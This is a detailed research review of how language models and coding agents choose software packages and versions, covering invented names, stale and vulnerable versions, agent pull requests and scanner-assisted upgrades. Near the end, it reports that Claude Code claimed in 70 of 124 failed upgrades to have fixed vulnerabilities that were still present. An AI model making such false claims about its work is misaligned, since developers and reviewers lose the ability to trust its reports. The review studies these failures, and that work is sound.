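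Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 525 Python tasks. They told the models to use an external library but didn't specify which. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, about as many as the benchmark's own solutions, which used 34.

NumPy, a package for numerical computing, appeared in the models' responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Using NumPy is not necessarily worse, but it adds a package that the task may not need. In a separate test, Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to start a database project, and every model chose SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses.

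Ye, Su and Qian (2025) similarly found in *ImportSnare* that DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn all 100 times they asked it to complete a line importing a machine-learning package. Randomness was turned off for this test, but turning it up did not make the choices much more varied. Documents retrieved and added to the prompt can also influence the model's choice of packages.

A popular package is usually safer than an unknown one because a squatter cannot take its name. But if many generated projects include the same few packages, a flaw anywhere in those packages' dependency trees can reach all of those projects.

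### Defences

The simplest defence is to look up each name in the registry before installing it. This is quick and catches every unregistered name, but it misses packages that someone has registered under a name models invent. The lookup also has to distinguish import names from package names, or it will reject correct code. *PackMonitor* applies monitoring while the model is writing and aims to eliminate invented names altogether. Even if that succeeds, a package that exists may still be unsafe to install.

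Another option is to add registry information to the prompt. Djire and colleagues found that this lowered the average rate across the eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell in Python, Ruby and Rust but rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or retrieval settings.

Retrying with a second model is less reliable if both models make the same mistakes. In Raj and Sahu's experiment, the larger Llama model produced acceptable code in only 14 of the 85 cases where Llama-3.1-8B had failed. A model from another family might do better, but Raj and Sahu did not test one.

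An allowlist of packages that an organisation has approved provides stronger protection, because the installer rejects every other name, including an invented one that somebody has since registered. However, someone has to review each new package, and developers who need an unusual one have to wait for approval. The list also has to cover transitive dependencies, since approving a package but not its dependencies leaves most of the tree unchecked. Approval can become outdated if a package later turns out to have a flaw or an attacker takes it over.

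A waiting period, such as npm's minimum age for new versions, blocks a squatter's package only for its first few days. An attacker can register the name early and wait, because a model may keep producing the same name for as long as people use that model. A name that is unregistered when first checked may also be registered months later, so the installer has to check again each time. Among the unpublished names that people registered in Churilov's study, the median registration came 89 days after the observation period began.

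Developers can also try to train a model not to invent package names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Ghostbusters* with a method they call adaptive unlearning. They have a model write code, then check the package names against PyPI. Further training makes the existing names more likely and the missing ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the model's output close to what it was. The model also rephrases the prompts, so that the training doesn't only correct its answer to one particular question.

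The share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.75% to 6.13% on its 16-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average score on coding tests also dropped, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The evaluation used 40 reworded versions of the 20 original training prompts, all for Python. It therefore shows that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but gives little evidence about new kinds of tasks.

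Unlearning also inherits the registry lookup's weakness. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training treats it as valid and makes the model more likely to recommend it. The researchers advise using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. Churilov's figures suggest that few names would need removing, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and not all of those registrations were malicious.

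## Library versions that models choose

A model can choose a version that exists but has known CVEs, as in the earlier cryptography example. Wang and colleagues built the PinTrace benchmark to test how often models pick such versions and whether the versions work with the surrounding code.

### How PinTrace works

PinTrace consists of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions asked between January 2020 and January 2026, each with an accepted answer that imports at least one third-party Python library. The questions cover 267 libraries, and OSV, an open vulnerability database, lists at least one CVE for each. Wang and colleagues chose only libraries with a listed CVE so that every task could produce a result, but their exposure rates therefore do not apply to Python packages in general.

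Ten models answered every question twice. For the inline test, the prompt asked for a version in a comment beside each import:

```python
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

For the manifest test, the study asked for the code and a `requirements.txt` file, a common Python manifest. The models had no access to a registry, so they had to rely on memory or hints in the question. Each model gave only one answer per question and format, so the study can't show how much a model's choices vary between runs.

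The researchers then checked whether each version exists on PyPI and looked it up in an index of CVEs built from OSV's data. If a model had named a library without a version, their program filled in the newest release as of February 2026. They report two main rates:

library vulnerability rate = library references whose version has a known CVE ÷ library references whose version exists

task exposure rate = tasks with at least one vulnerable reference ÷ all tasks

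Suppose a model answers three questions as follows.

| Task | Libraries in the answer | Existing versions | Versions with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | requests 2.31.0 and djangorestframework 3.14.0, which have CVEs, and two libraries without any | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | opencv-python 4.8.0, which nobody ever published, and one library without a CVE | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | django without a version, for which the program fills in a release with a CVE | 1 | 1 |

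The library vulnerability rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, and the task exposure rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Replacing requests 2.31.0 with a safe release would lower the library vulnerability rate to 33% but leave the task exposure rate unchanged, because djangorestframework would still expose task 1. Task 3 counts as exposed even though the model chose no version.

### How often models give versions, and how old these are

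In the inline test, the models gave versions for 26.83% (Qwen3-30B) to 95.18% (GPT-5.4) of library references. In the manifest test, the range was 6.45% (GPT-5.4) to 59.19%. A requirements file works without versions, and most models wrote mainly library names without versions. Omitting versions makes the installation less predictable but lets the installer pick a recent release.

In the inline test, 2,998 of the version strings (11.23%) matched no published release. In 241 of these cases, the model had used an import name that differs from the package's name. The other 2,757 were plausible numbers that the maintainers never used. For example, several models specified opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. An invented version makes the installation fail, but it is less dangerous than an invented package name because a stranger cannot normally publish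 a release of somebody else's package.

The versions that do exist tend to be old. Wang and colleagues found that, depending on the model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Both ends of that range are uncertain. The researchers had no official cutoff for six of the ten models, so they used the models' own answers. These six include Kimi K2.5, which has the shortest lag, and Qwen3.5-397B, which has the longest. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that such answers can be years off. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024 and a test of the model's knowledge of events pointed to September 2023.

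The release dates of the chosen versions don't depend on these cutoffs, and they are similar across models. The median version was released in July 2023 for Kimi K2.5, June 2023 for Qwen3.5-397B, and March and May 2023 for two older Qwen models. A newer model does not necessarily choose newer library versions.

The models also tend to choose the same releases. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given for requests, a package for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although PyPI offers more than 50 releases of it. For djangorestframework, 73% were 3.14.0, and for NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. If one of these releases has a flaw, users of many models can end up with it.

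### Why models might prefer old releases

Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to the training text. A model writes the version number that seems most likely in context. A release that has been out for years appears in more tutorials, forum answers and manifests than one from last month, so a model is more likely to write the older number. The older release has also had more time to accumulate CVEs.

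Other research supports parts of this explanation. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a source often ends well before its official cutoff, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old pages. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) studied deprecated functions that have replacements. All six open models tested gave the deprecated function a higher probability than its replacement when the surrounding code was outdated. The replacement was more likely when that code was up to date.

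The second result also suggests another cause, the age of the questions. Three quarters of the PinTrace questions date from 2020 to 2022, and some may contain old code or mention old versions. A model that answers in the style of the question would then choose older releases than it would for a new project. Wang and colleagues did not count versions in any training data or compare old questions with new ones, so their study cannot separate the two causes.

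### How many tasks are exposed

In the inline test, task exposure ranged from 36.70% for Qwen3-30B to 55.70% for Kimi K2.5. The library vulnerability rate ranged from 32.85% to 45.78%. Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions were rated High or Critical, compared with 28.90% of all the Python vulnerabilities in OSV. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an old version often has several CVEs and a single severe one may be enough to give the version a High or Critical rating.

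Depending on the model, between 72.27% and 91.37% of the distinct CVEs were disclosed before its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues conclude that the exposure was avoidable in principle. But a CVE can appear in the training data without the model being able to connect it to the version number it generates. The highest share is for Qwen3.5-397B, whose January 2026 cutoff comes from the model's own output. If the true date is earlier, the share may be lower.

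These rates come from a test in which models had to name versions from memory for libraries with a history of flaws. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that only 2.46% of dependency decisions in real pull requests by coding agents introduced a known vulnerability.

### Vulnerable versions that no model chose

Django 6.0.1 was the most frequent vulnerable version in the inline test, specified 400 times according to Wang and colleagues. It was released on 6 January 2026 (Django, 2026), months after the cutoff of nearly every model tested. GPT-5.4, for example, has a cutoff of August 2025, and Wang and colleagues report that it never gave a version released after that month. Yet they also report that all ten models chose Django 6.0.1.

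The likely explanation is that a model wrote `import django` without a version and the program filled in the newest release, 6.0.1. Versions filled in this way do enter the results. In the manifest test, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of its 2,728 library references, but the study counts 427 vulnerable versions, so the program must have filled in at least about 251 of them.

The dates also suggest that the program combined a list of releases from January with a list of vulnerabilities from late February. Django 6.0.2, released on 3 February 2026, fixed six flaws, three of them rated high severity. If the program treated 6.0.1 as the newest release, its list of releases must have ended before that day. Its list of vulnerabilities seems to be newer, because the study also lists Flask 3.1.2 among the most frequent vulnerable choices, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) dates a flaw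 in that release to 19 February. Anyone who installed Django in late February without specifying a version would normally have received 6.0.2.

The Flask flaw can also make a model's own choice look worse than it was. OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) reports that it affects Flask 3.1.2 and all earlier versions, including 2.3.3, which is also in the study's top five. No model could have learned of the flaw from training data that ended before February. OSV rates its severity 2.3 out of 10, and GitLab lists several conditions that must all hold before it poses a risk, including a particular kind of caching server in front of the application.

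However, the fallback can't explain most of the inline results for the models that nearly always gave a version. GPT-5.4 left only about 115 references without a version, while 827 of its versions were vulnerable. Even if every fallback version was vulnerable, the model itself chose at least 712 of the 827. By the same reasoning, at least 347 of its 462 exposed tasks contained a vulnerable version that it chose. Counting only those tasks, its exposure rate would still be about 35%. For Qwen3-30B, which left out almost three quarters of the versions, the published figures are not detailed enough to separate the model's choices from the program's.

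### Transitive packages

PinTrace checked for CVEs only in the libraries that appear in a model's answer. It installed their transitive dependencies for the compatibility tests, but nobody checked those packages for CVEs. In Arafat's sample, the median Python project had one transitive package for every direct one, so the check may have missed about half of the packages a typical answer would install.

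A task that PinTrace counts as safe can therefore still inherit a vulnerability. An old direct dependency may make this more likely if its manifest excludes newer releases of the packages it needs. The fallback can make the exposure rates too high, and the missing packages make them too low. The study provides no way to tell which effect is larger.

### Whether a safe release is close by

A developer who finds a vulnerable version would normally look for a patched release in the same major version, which should not break existing code. But Wang and colleagues found 1,289 vulnerable combinations of library and version, and for 95.11% of them, no release in the same major version was free of CVEs. Taken literally, this figure means almost every fix requires a major upgrade, and possibly code changes.

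Advisories for the most popular choices list fixes within the same major version. GitLab lists a flaw in requests 2.31.0 that version 2.32.4 fixes, and one in djangorestframework 3.14.0 that version 3.15.2 fixes. Django 6.0.2 fixes the six flaws in 6.0.1.

The strict criterion may partly explain the discrepancy. A newer release that repairs every flaw in the old one still fails if it has one minor flaw of its own. The dates may also contribute, because a list of releases that ended in January would contain no Flask release without the February flaw and no Django 6 release with the February repairs. The 95.11% figure is therefore a poor guide to how hard an upgrade would be. A developer needs to know which of the current version's flaws a given upgrade removes.

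### Versions that do not work with the code

A version can also be wrong because it does not install or because it lacks functions that the generated code calls. Wang and colleagues installed the libraries from each answer in a fresh Python 3.12 environment, then ran a type checker, which looks for calls to missing functions without running the code. In the inline test, the share of answers that passed both steps ranged from 19.70% for MiniMax M2.5 to 63.20% for GPT-5.4.

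Failed installations were the most common problem for every model, affecting 124 to 472 of the 1,000 tasks. The most frequent cause was a conflict between dependencies. Suppose an answer pins package P, which needs version 1 of package R, and package Q, which needs version 2 of R. npm would install both versions, but a Python environment holds only one, so the installation fails. The model has to choose versions of P and Q with compatible transitive requirements, without access to those requirements.

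Another cause was that Python 3.12 removed distutils, a built-in module for building and installing packages that many older packages rely on. Python 3.12 came out in October 2023, a few months after the median library version that Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen models chose. Wang and colleagues repeated the inline test with several Python versions on tasks from BigCodeBench, an established set of programming problems. The table gives the share of answers that installed and passed the type checker.

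| Model | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.78% | 78.72% | 27.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.25% | 41.08% | 19.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.77% | 34.19% | 13.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.95% | 21.89% | 17.34% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 ranks first of the ten models with Python 3.12 but seventh with 3.10. This contradicts their statement that the ranking stays the same across Python versions.

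BigCodeBench also includes tests that run the code and check its results. On Python 3.12, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of these tasks when they had to give versions inline, mostly because the code never ran. The tenth, GPT-5.4, passed 48.62%. With a requirements file, where missing versions usually defaulted to the newest release, all ten models passed between 30.39% and 51.38%.

To confirm that the library versions caused the installation failures, the researchers changed only the versions and kept the generated code the same. They used inline answers that had failed to install and whose versions had no known CVEs. For each library that caused an error, they tried up to three releases before and three after the model's choice, with at most 40 combinations per task. This repaired the installation in 17.19% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 55.00% for Qwen3-30B, with the other models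 in between. Only five of the repaired answers gained a new CVE.

The experiment shows that a slightly different version would often have prevented the failure. The remaining failures are not evidence of faulty code, because a package that needs distutils may not have dropped it until many releases later, outside the range of the search. Some of the code was faulty, however. Only 28 of the 103 MiniMax M2.5 answers that now installed also passed the type checker, and that model often wrote invalid Python when it had to add version comments.

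### Asking for safe versions and supplying them

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would help. One version of the inline prompt told the model to avoid releases with known CVEs. Another, which they call version anchoring, specified a release for each library the task needed. This was the newest release without a known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. The table shows the task exposure rates.

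| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety instruction | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.20% | 44.00% | 10.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.50% | 54.80% | 15.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.70% | 51.90% | 15.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.00% | 54.60% | 25.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.70% | 54.90% | 22.30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.40% | 49.40% | 15.80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.70% | 50.80% | 17.00% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.70% | 36.80% | 23.00% |
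| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.10% | 50.20% | 19.10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.70% | 49.90% | 27.60% |

The safety instruction lowered exposure by at most 2.2 percentage points and raised it for four models. Each model answered each question only once, so most of these changes could be chance, although the 4.3-point increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance. The instruction did change what some models wrote. For example, the share of Kimi K2.5's BigCodeBench answers that installed and passed the type checker rose from 32.60% to 60.22%. The model may have switched to newer releases without being able to distinguish the safe ones.

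Supplying versions worked much better and also made the code more likely to run. DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate on BigCodeBench rose from 15.61% to 41.27%. GPT-5.4, which already chose versions that installed, did not improve. Adding descriptions of the library's functions to the prompt made little further difference.

Some exposure remained, partly because the researchers' data contained no CVE-free release for 8.67% of the libraries. Wang and colleagues infer that the models also used libraries that were not on the supplied list and chose versions for them from memory, because every model's library vulnerability rate stayed above 8.67%. The inference is weak because 8.67% is a share of distinct libraries, and a single popular library without a safe release can push the rate well above it.

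Flask may be such a library, since all its releases up to 3.1.2 have the February flaw. It appears in 61 of the 1,000 tasks, and Django, which may have the same problem, appears in 88. Together they could account for a large part of the remaining exposure. The fallback may also contribute, since the four models with the most remaining exposure are among the five that most often left out versions in the ordinary inline test.

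The same vulnerability data was used to choose the supplied versions and to score the answers. In practice, someone would have to update the list of supplied versions as new advisories appear.

### Newer models with access to a registry

A coding agent can look up the latest release or let the package manager choose a version instead of relying on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems, and ran each task three times. The prompts asked for a feature and did not mention dependencies. A declared version counted as stale if it excluded the latest release.

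Among the runs that declared the expected dependency, Opus gave a stale version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). Neither gave a stale version in the PyPI runs, of which Opus had 21 and DeepSeek 23. The agents usually added Python packages with a command that fetches the latest release, or wrote a version range with no upper limit. PinTrace's results for Python are therefore weak evidence about an agent that uses such a command.

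Most of the stale versions were in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds from a file listing reusable steps and their versions. It has no command for adding a step, and both agents wrote an old version from memory in all 30 runs. For example, they used `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

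The difference between the two agents was largest for Maven. Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and gave a stale version in six, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and gave a stale version in 19. Checking did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index, and once saw the latest release of a database package but chose an older one "for predictability".

A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues did not count CVEs. Some of the old versions were also sensible choices, such as the old Kotlin releases that both agents chose for a project that had to run on Java 7.

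The researchers' tool, also called YUL, checks each manifest before the agent saves it, blocks any stale or non-existent dependency, and tells the agent which version to use. With YUL running, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible attack because the message recommended releases newer than the model's training data. In one case, DeepSeek responded that version 7 of a GitHub Actions step did not exist.

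The latest release is not always the safest. Django 6.0.1, for example, was the latest release until its successor fixed six flaws. Always requiring the newest version also conflicts with package managers' waiting periods for new releases. Supplying the newest release without known CVEs, as in PinTrace, avoids flaws that are already public, but it can still select a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

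### A vendor's study of upgrade advice

Sonatype has tested which upgrades models recommend for packages that a project already uses. In its *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 had no access to a registry, and 27.76% of its 36,870 upgrade recommendations for Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET packages referred to versions that do not exist. Sonatype sells the kind of vulnerability data that it concludes models need, so its comparisons with its own product deserve caution.

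A follow-up, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, added newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The share of invented versions fell from about one in four in earlier models to about one in 16 in the best. Over the same period, the share of recommendations to keep the current version rose from about 17% to 33%. Sonatype argues that the models mainly became more cautious. They also appear to have become more accurate. Based on Sonatype's figures, invented versions fell from about 30% to about 9% of recommendations other than keeping the current version.

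Advice to keep the current version is often right, and 93% to 95% of it concerned packages without known vulnerabilities. In the other cases, it left a flaw that an upgrade might have removed. The most cautious models left 800 to 900 High and Critical vulnerabilities in place this way. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave this advice for the same 356 vulnerable packages, so models from different companies can agree on a bad recommendation too.

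Following all of a model's recommendations left about 5,300 High and Critical vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the earliest model tested, and about 4,100 with Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 was more cautious. Most of the remaining vulnerabilities must have come from upgrades to vulnerable versions, since advice to change nothing accounts for at most 900.

Sonatype reports that adding its data removes 60% to 70% of the remaining High and Critical vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the same report puts the number remaining before that step at 10,830 to 14,325, far more than 4,100, and does not explain the difference. PinTrace gives more reliable evidence that outside data helps, because it tested the same models on the same questions with and without supplied versions.

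## Dependency changes made by coding agents

The models in PinTrace had to name versions from memory. A coding agent can look them up because it combines a language model with a harness, a program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and returns the results. If a developer asks an agent to add PDF invoices to the web application that uses package A, the agent can open `package.json` to see what the project already uses. It can install a PDF package with npm, read the error if the resolver finds no compatible versions, and try another release. It can also query the registry or run the project's tests. The model's output determines which of these steps the agent takes, except for any the harness forces.

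The agent has five options. It can reuse a package that the project already has, perhaps a charting package that also exports PDFs. It can add a new package, update an existing one to a release with the missing feature, or remove one that the change makes redundant. It can also write the PDF code itself instead of using a package. Only adding, updating or removing a package changes the manifest, so researchers can learn little from manifests about how often agents choose the other two options.

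### Vulnerable versions in real pull requests

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) compared manifests before and after 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and 6,618 by humans. The pull requests came from 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars and contained 117,062 dependency changes in seven ecosystems, 71.8% of them in npm. The agents' changes were 45.0% additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% updates.

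The researchers checked whether the version chosen in each addition or update had a known vulnerability. They counted only vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request, so its author could in principle have known about them.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Additions and updates to a vulnerable version | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
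| Share of these with a patched release | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of these that need a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

A patched release existed for most of the vulnerable versions, so a check during the pull request could have prevented many of these choices. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, since more than a third required upgrading to a new major version. This may be because agents picked releases from older major versions that no longer received fixes, but Singla and colleagues did not measure how old the releases were.

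The researchers also calculated a net effect, which is the number of vulnerable dependencies that a group fixed minus the number it introduced:

agents: 826 − 924 = −98

humans: 1,975 − 659 = +1,316

Here, a fix is an update or removal that takes a vulnerable version out of the manifest. By these definitions, an update from one vulnerable version to another counts as both a fix and an introduction, and the two cancel out.

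The calculation counts each dependency once, however many vulnerabilities it has. Singla and colleagues also list the individual vulnerabilities by severity, and adding these up gives a worse result for agents. Agents introduced 2,418 vulnerabilities and fixed 1,439, a net effect of −979. The net effect for humans hardly changes, at +1,245. However, only 12.0% of the vulnerabilities that agents introduced were critical, compared with 23.3% for humans.

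### How often agents add packages

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests from the same collection but described agents as reluctant to add packages. Of these pull requests, 29.5% imported at least one library, counting modules built into the language, 21.8% imported an external package, and only 1.3% added a new dependency to a manifest. If these figures are right, agents mostly reuse packages that a project already has.

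| Language | Pull requests | Pull requests that add dependencies | New dependencies | Share with a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 | 95 | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 | 203 | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 | 593 | 46.9% |
| All four | 26,760 | 345 | 2,128 | 75.0% |

The 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' 45.0% is a share of dependency changes. A single pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages, so there can be many additions even if few pull requests contain any. Singla and colleagues also covered more ecosystems and about 6,800 more agent pull requests.

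These differences do not fully explain why the two studies' results disagree. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions by agents, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Lockfiles can't explain the gap, because both studies worked from manifests. The mismatch is greatest for JavaScript. Most of the changes in Singla and colleagues' study were in npm, yet Twist and Zhang found only 95 new JavaScript and TypeScript dependencies.

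Twist and Zhang's extraction method may be responsible. They searched for text patterns in diffs, which show only the changed lines and a few lines around them. In `package.json`, a line such as `"zod": "^3.0.0"` declares a dependency only if it is inside the dependencies block, and the diff may not show the start of the block. A program that looks for that start would mainly detect dependencies in newly created manifests, which diffs show in full. This would fit the averages of about 11 new dependencies per pull request for JavaScript and TypeScript and 13 for Go, which also groups dependencies in blocks. The averages for Python and C# were six and five. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their method may miss cases where the diff lacks context. The 1.3% is therefore probably too low, and the Python figure of 2.8% may be a better guide.

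Agents stated a version for 75.0% of new dependencies. This finding is less sensitive to missing cases, although more JavaScript entries would change the average. In PinTrace's manifest test, no model gave a version for more than 59.19% of its library references. An agent can copy the style of the entries already in a manifest, and install commands often write a version automatically.

Many of the new dependencies were testing and development tools, such as pytest and xUnit, so a flaw in one of them may never reach the finished product.

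### Whether agents are worse than humans

The comparison with human developers depends heavily on what each group's pull requests were for. A developer who reads an advisory may open a pull request just to replace the vulnerable package, while an agent asked to add a feature may never touch that package. Singla and colleagues did not separate the pull requests by purpose, and they treat the human figures as context rather than as a controlled comparison.

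Most of the gap in net effect comes from fixes. Humans did more security maintenance in these projects, possibly because nobody asked the agents to do it. If agents had chosen vulnerable versions as rarely as humans did, they would have introduced about 617 instead of 924, and their net effect would have been about +209, still far below the human figure of +1,316.

The rates for additions and updates are a better test of judgement, since both groups were choosing a version, but the groups may have worked on different packages. The changes are also not independent. One pull request can modify many entries, so a few large ones could account for much of the difference between 2.46% and 1.64%.

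The order reverses when vulnerable dependencies are counted per pull request. In this data, humans introduced about ten per 100 pull requests, while agents introduced fewer than three. Humans also made almost ten dependency changes per pull request, against 1.6 for agents. The rate per pull request is useful to a maintainer deciding how closely to review an agent's pull request, but it is a poor measure of how well either group chooses versions.

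All these counts include proposals that maintainers rejected, so the −98 is not the number of vulnerable dependencies that agents left in real projects. In Twist and Zhang's sample, maintainers merged 72.5% of agent pull requests, but only 57.4% of those that added dependencies.

The data is also old by the standards of coding agents. The collection, AIDev, ends on 1 August 2025, according to *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026). It covers five agents unevenly. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests by OpenAI Codex and only 459 by Claude Code. But most Codex pull requests did not change dependencies, and GitHub Copilot and Devin made 63.1% of the dependency changes. The 2.46% therefore mainly describes those two products as they were in mid-2025.

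Like PinTrace, the study by Singla and colleagues covers only direct dependencies, so it misses any flaws that an added package brings in through its own dependencies. It also misses the benefit of an update that removes a vulnerable transitive dependency. Nobody has established whether including the whole dependency tree would narrow or widen the gap between agents and humans.

### Why direct prompting gives much higher rates

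In PinTrace, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks contained a vulnerable version, which seems hard to reconcile with 2.46%. Part of the gap arises because PinTrace's rates are per task, and one vulnerable library exposes the whole task. GPT-5.4, for example, named about 2.7 libraries per task. If each had an independent 2.46% chance of being vulnerable, about 6.5% of tasks would be exposed. That is still far below PinTrace's range, so most of the gap must have other causes.

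The two studies differ in the packages they cover and the vulnerabilities they count. Wang and colleagues tested only libraries with at least one CVE, while real pull requests also contain many packages that have never had an advisory. Wang and colleagues also counted every CVE in their database, including some published after the models were trained, whereas Singla and colleagues counted only flaws that were already public when the pull request appeared.

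An agent can also leave out the version, accept the package manager's choice, or follow what the project already uses, instead of recalling a version from memory. Finally, Singla and colleagues counted a manifest as unchanged when their program could not read it reliably, which probably lowers their rate somewhat.

The two figures are not interchangeable, and no study has measured how much an agent's tools help by running the same tasks with and without them.

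### A benchmark for dependency decisions

Pull requests show what an agent changed but not whether the change was necessary. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, which draws on the same data as Singla and colleagues' paper, proposes a benchmark called DepDec-Bench to test dependency decisions directly. Its four task families include reuse and justified addition.

A reuse task might ask for a feature that fetches web pages in a project that already has a package for this. An agent that installs a second package would fail even if its code works, because it enlarges the dependency tree for no benefit. A task that justifies an addition might involve reading a complicated file format that no existing dependency supports. An agent that refuses to add anything could do worse on this task than one that picks a well-maintained package. Including both kinds of task prevents an agent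 from scoring well by always adding packages or never adding them.

### Whether agents look for vulnerabilities

Coding agents do not always check a vulnerability database before installing a package, even when they can. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up Python projects whose requirements files pinned popular packages to versions with known CVEs. They tested each of ten packages three times with each of nine combinations of harness and model. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs, and none of the harnesses checked a vulnerability database first.

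The agents were following the project's instructions, and a developer might not want an agent to refuse. A warning would have been useful, but only Claude Opus 4.8 gave one. It named the CVE after installation in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and in 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned the vulnerability.

Telling the agent to check versions can help. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to install a vulnerable release of urllib3, a Python package for web requests, in two of ten runs without this instruction and in all ten with it. Telling models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference in PinTrace, but those models had to come up with a safe version, while Bagmar and Saraf's agent only had to recognise that a given version was vulnerable.

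Package managers can also warn about vulnerabilities, but users benefit only if the agent passes the warning on. Bagmar and Saraf had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of three ecosystems. With Python's pip and Rust's Cargo, which print no security warnings during installation, neither agent reported any CVEs. npm's automatic audit did print warnings, though only after the package was installed. Opus relayed them in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in one.

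GitHub automatically checks the dependencies that several coding agents add. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes a check that compares new dependencies with the GitHub advisory database. If it finds a problem, Copilot tries to resolve it before finishing the pull request. GitHub introduced the check in October 2025, after the period that Singla and colleagues studied. *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes its extension to other agents on the platform, including Claude and Codex.

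In May, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a separate tool that lets agents check dependencies before they propose a change. The agent runs this check only when a developer asks for it. Developers can also assign an existing vulnerability alert to an agent. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), the agent can return to an older safe version if a package contains malware and no fixed release exists. GitHub advises developers to review every such fix.

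### How much a vulnerability scanner helps

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of agents with vulnerability data. Most of the researchers work for Snyk, which sells a vulnerability scanner. They selected 307 upgrades from 43 open-source projects in Java, JavaScript and Python. Each upgrade had to remove specific vulnerabilities that Snyk's scanner had found. An agent passed only if the dependencies installed, a new scan did not find those vulnerabilities, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed.

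The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in two setups. In the first, they gave it the name of the package to upgrade, but it had to find a safe version itself, for example by searching the web. In the second, they also gave it Snyk's scan results and recommended version, and let it run the scanner. They compared both setups with a simple program that only set the package to the recommended version.

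| | Recommended version only | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with Snyk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted vulnerabilities removed | 62.2% | 63.5% | 83.7% |
| Tests still pass | 80.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| All checks passed | 46.9% | 59.6% | 77.5% |

Without Snyk's data, Claude Code rarely broke a project, but it often left the vulnerability in place. In 64 cases it upgraded to a version that was still vulnerable according to Snyk, compared with 13 when it had the data. In 70 of its 124 failures, it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the scanner still found. Passing tests alone would not show a developer that these claims were false.

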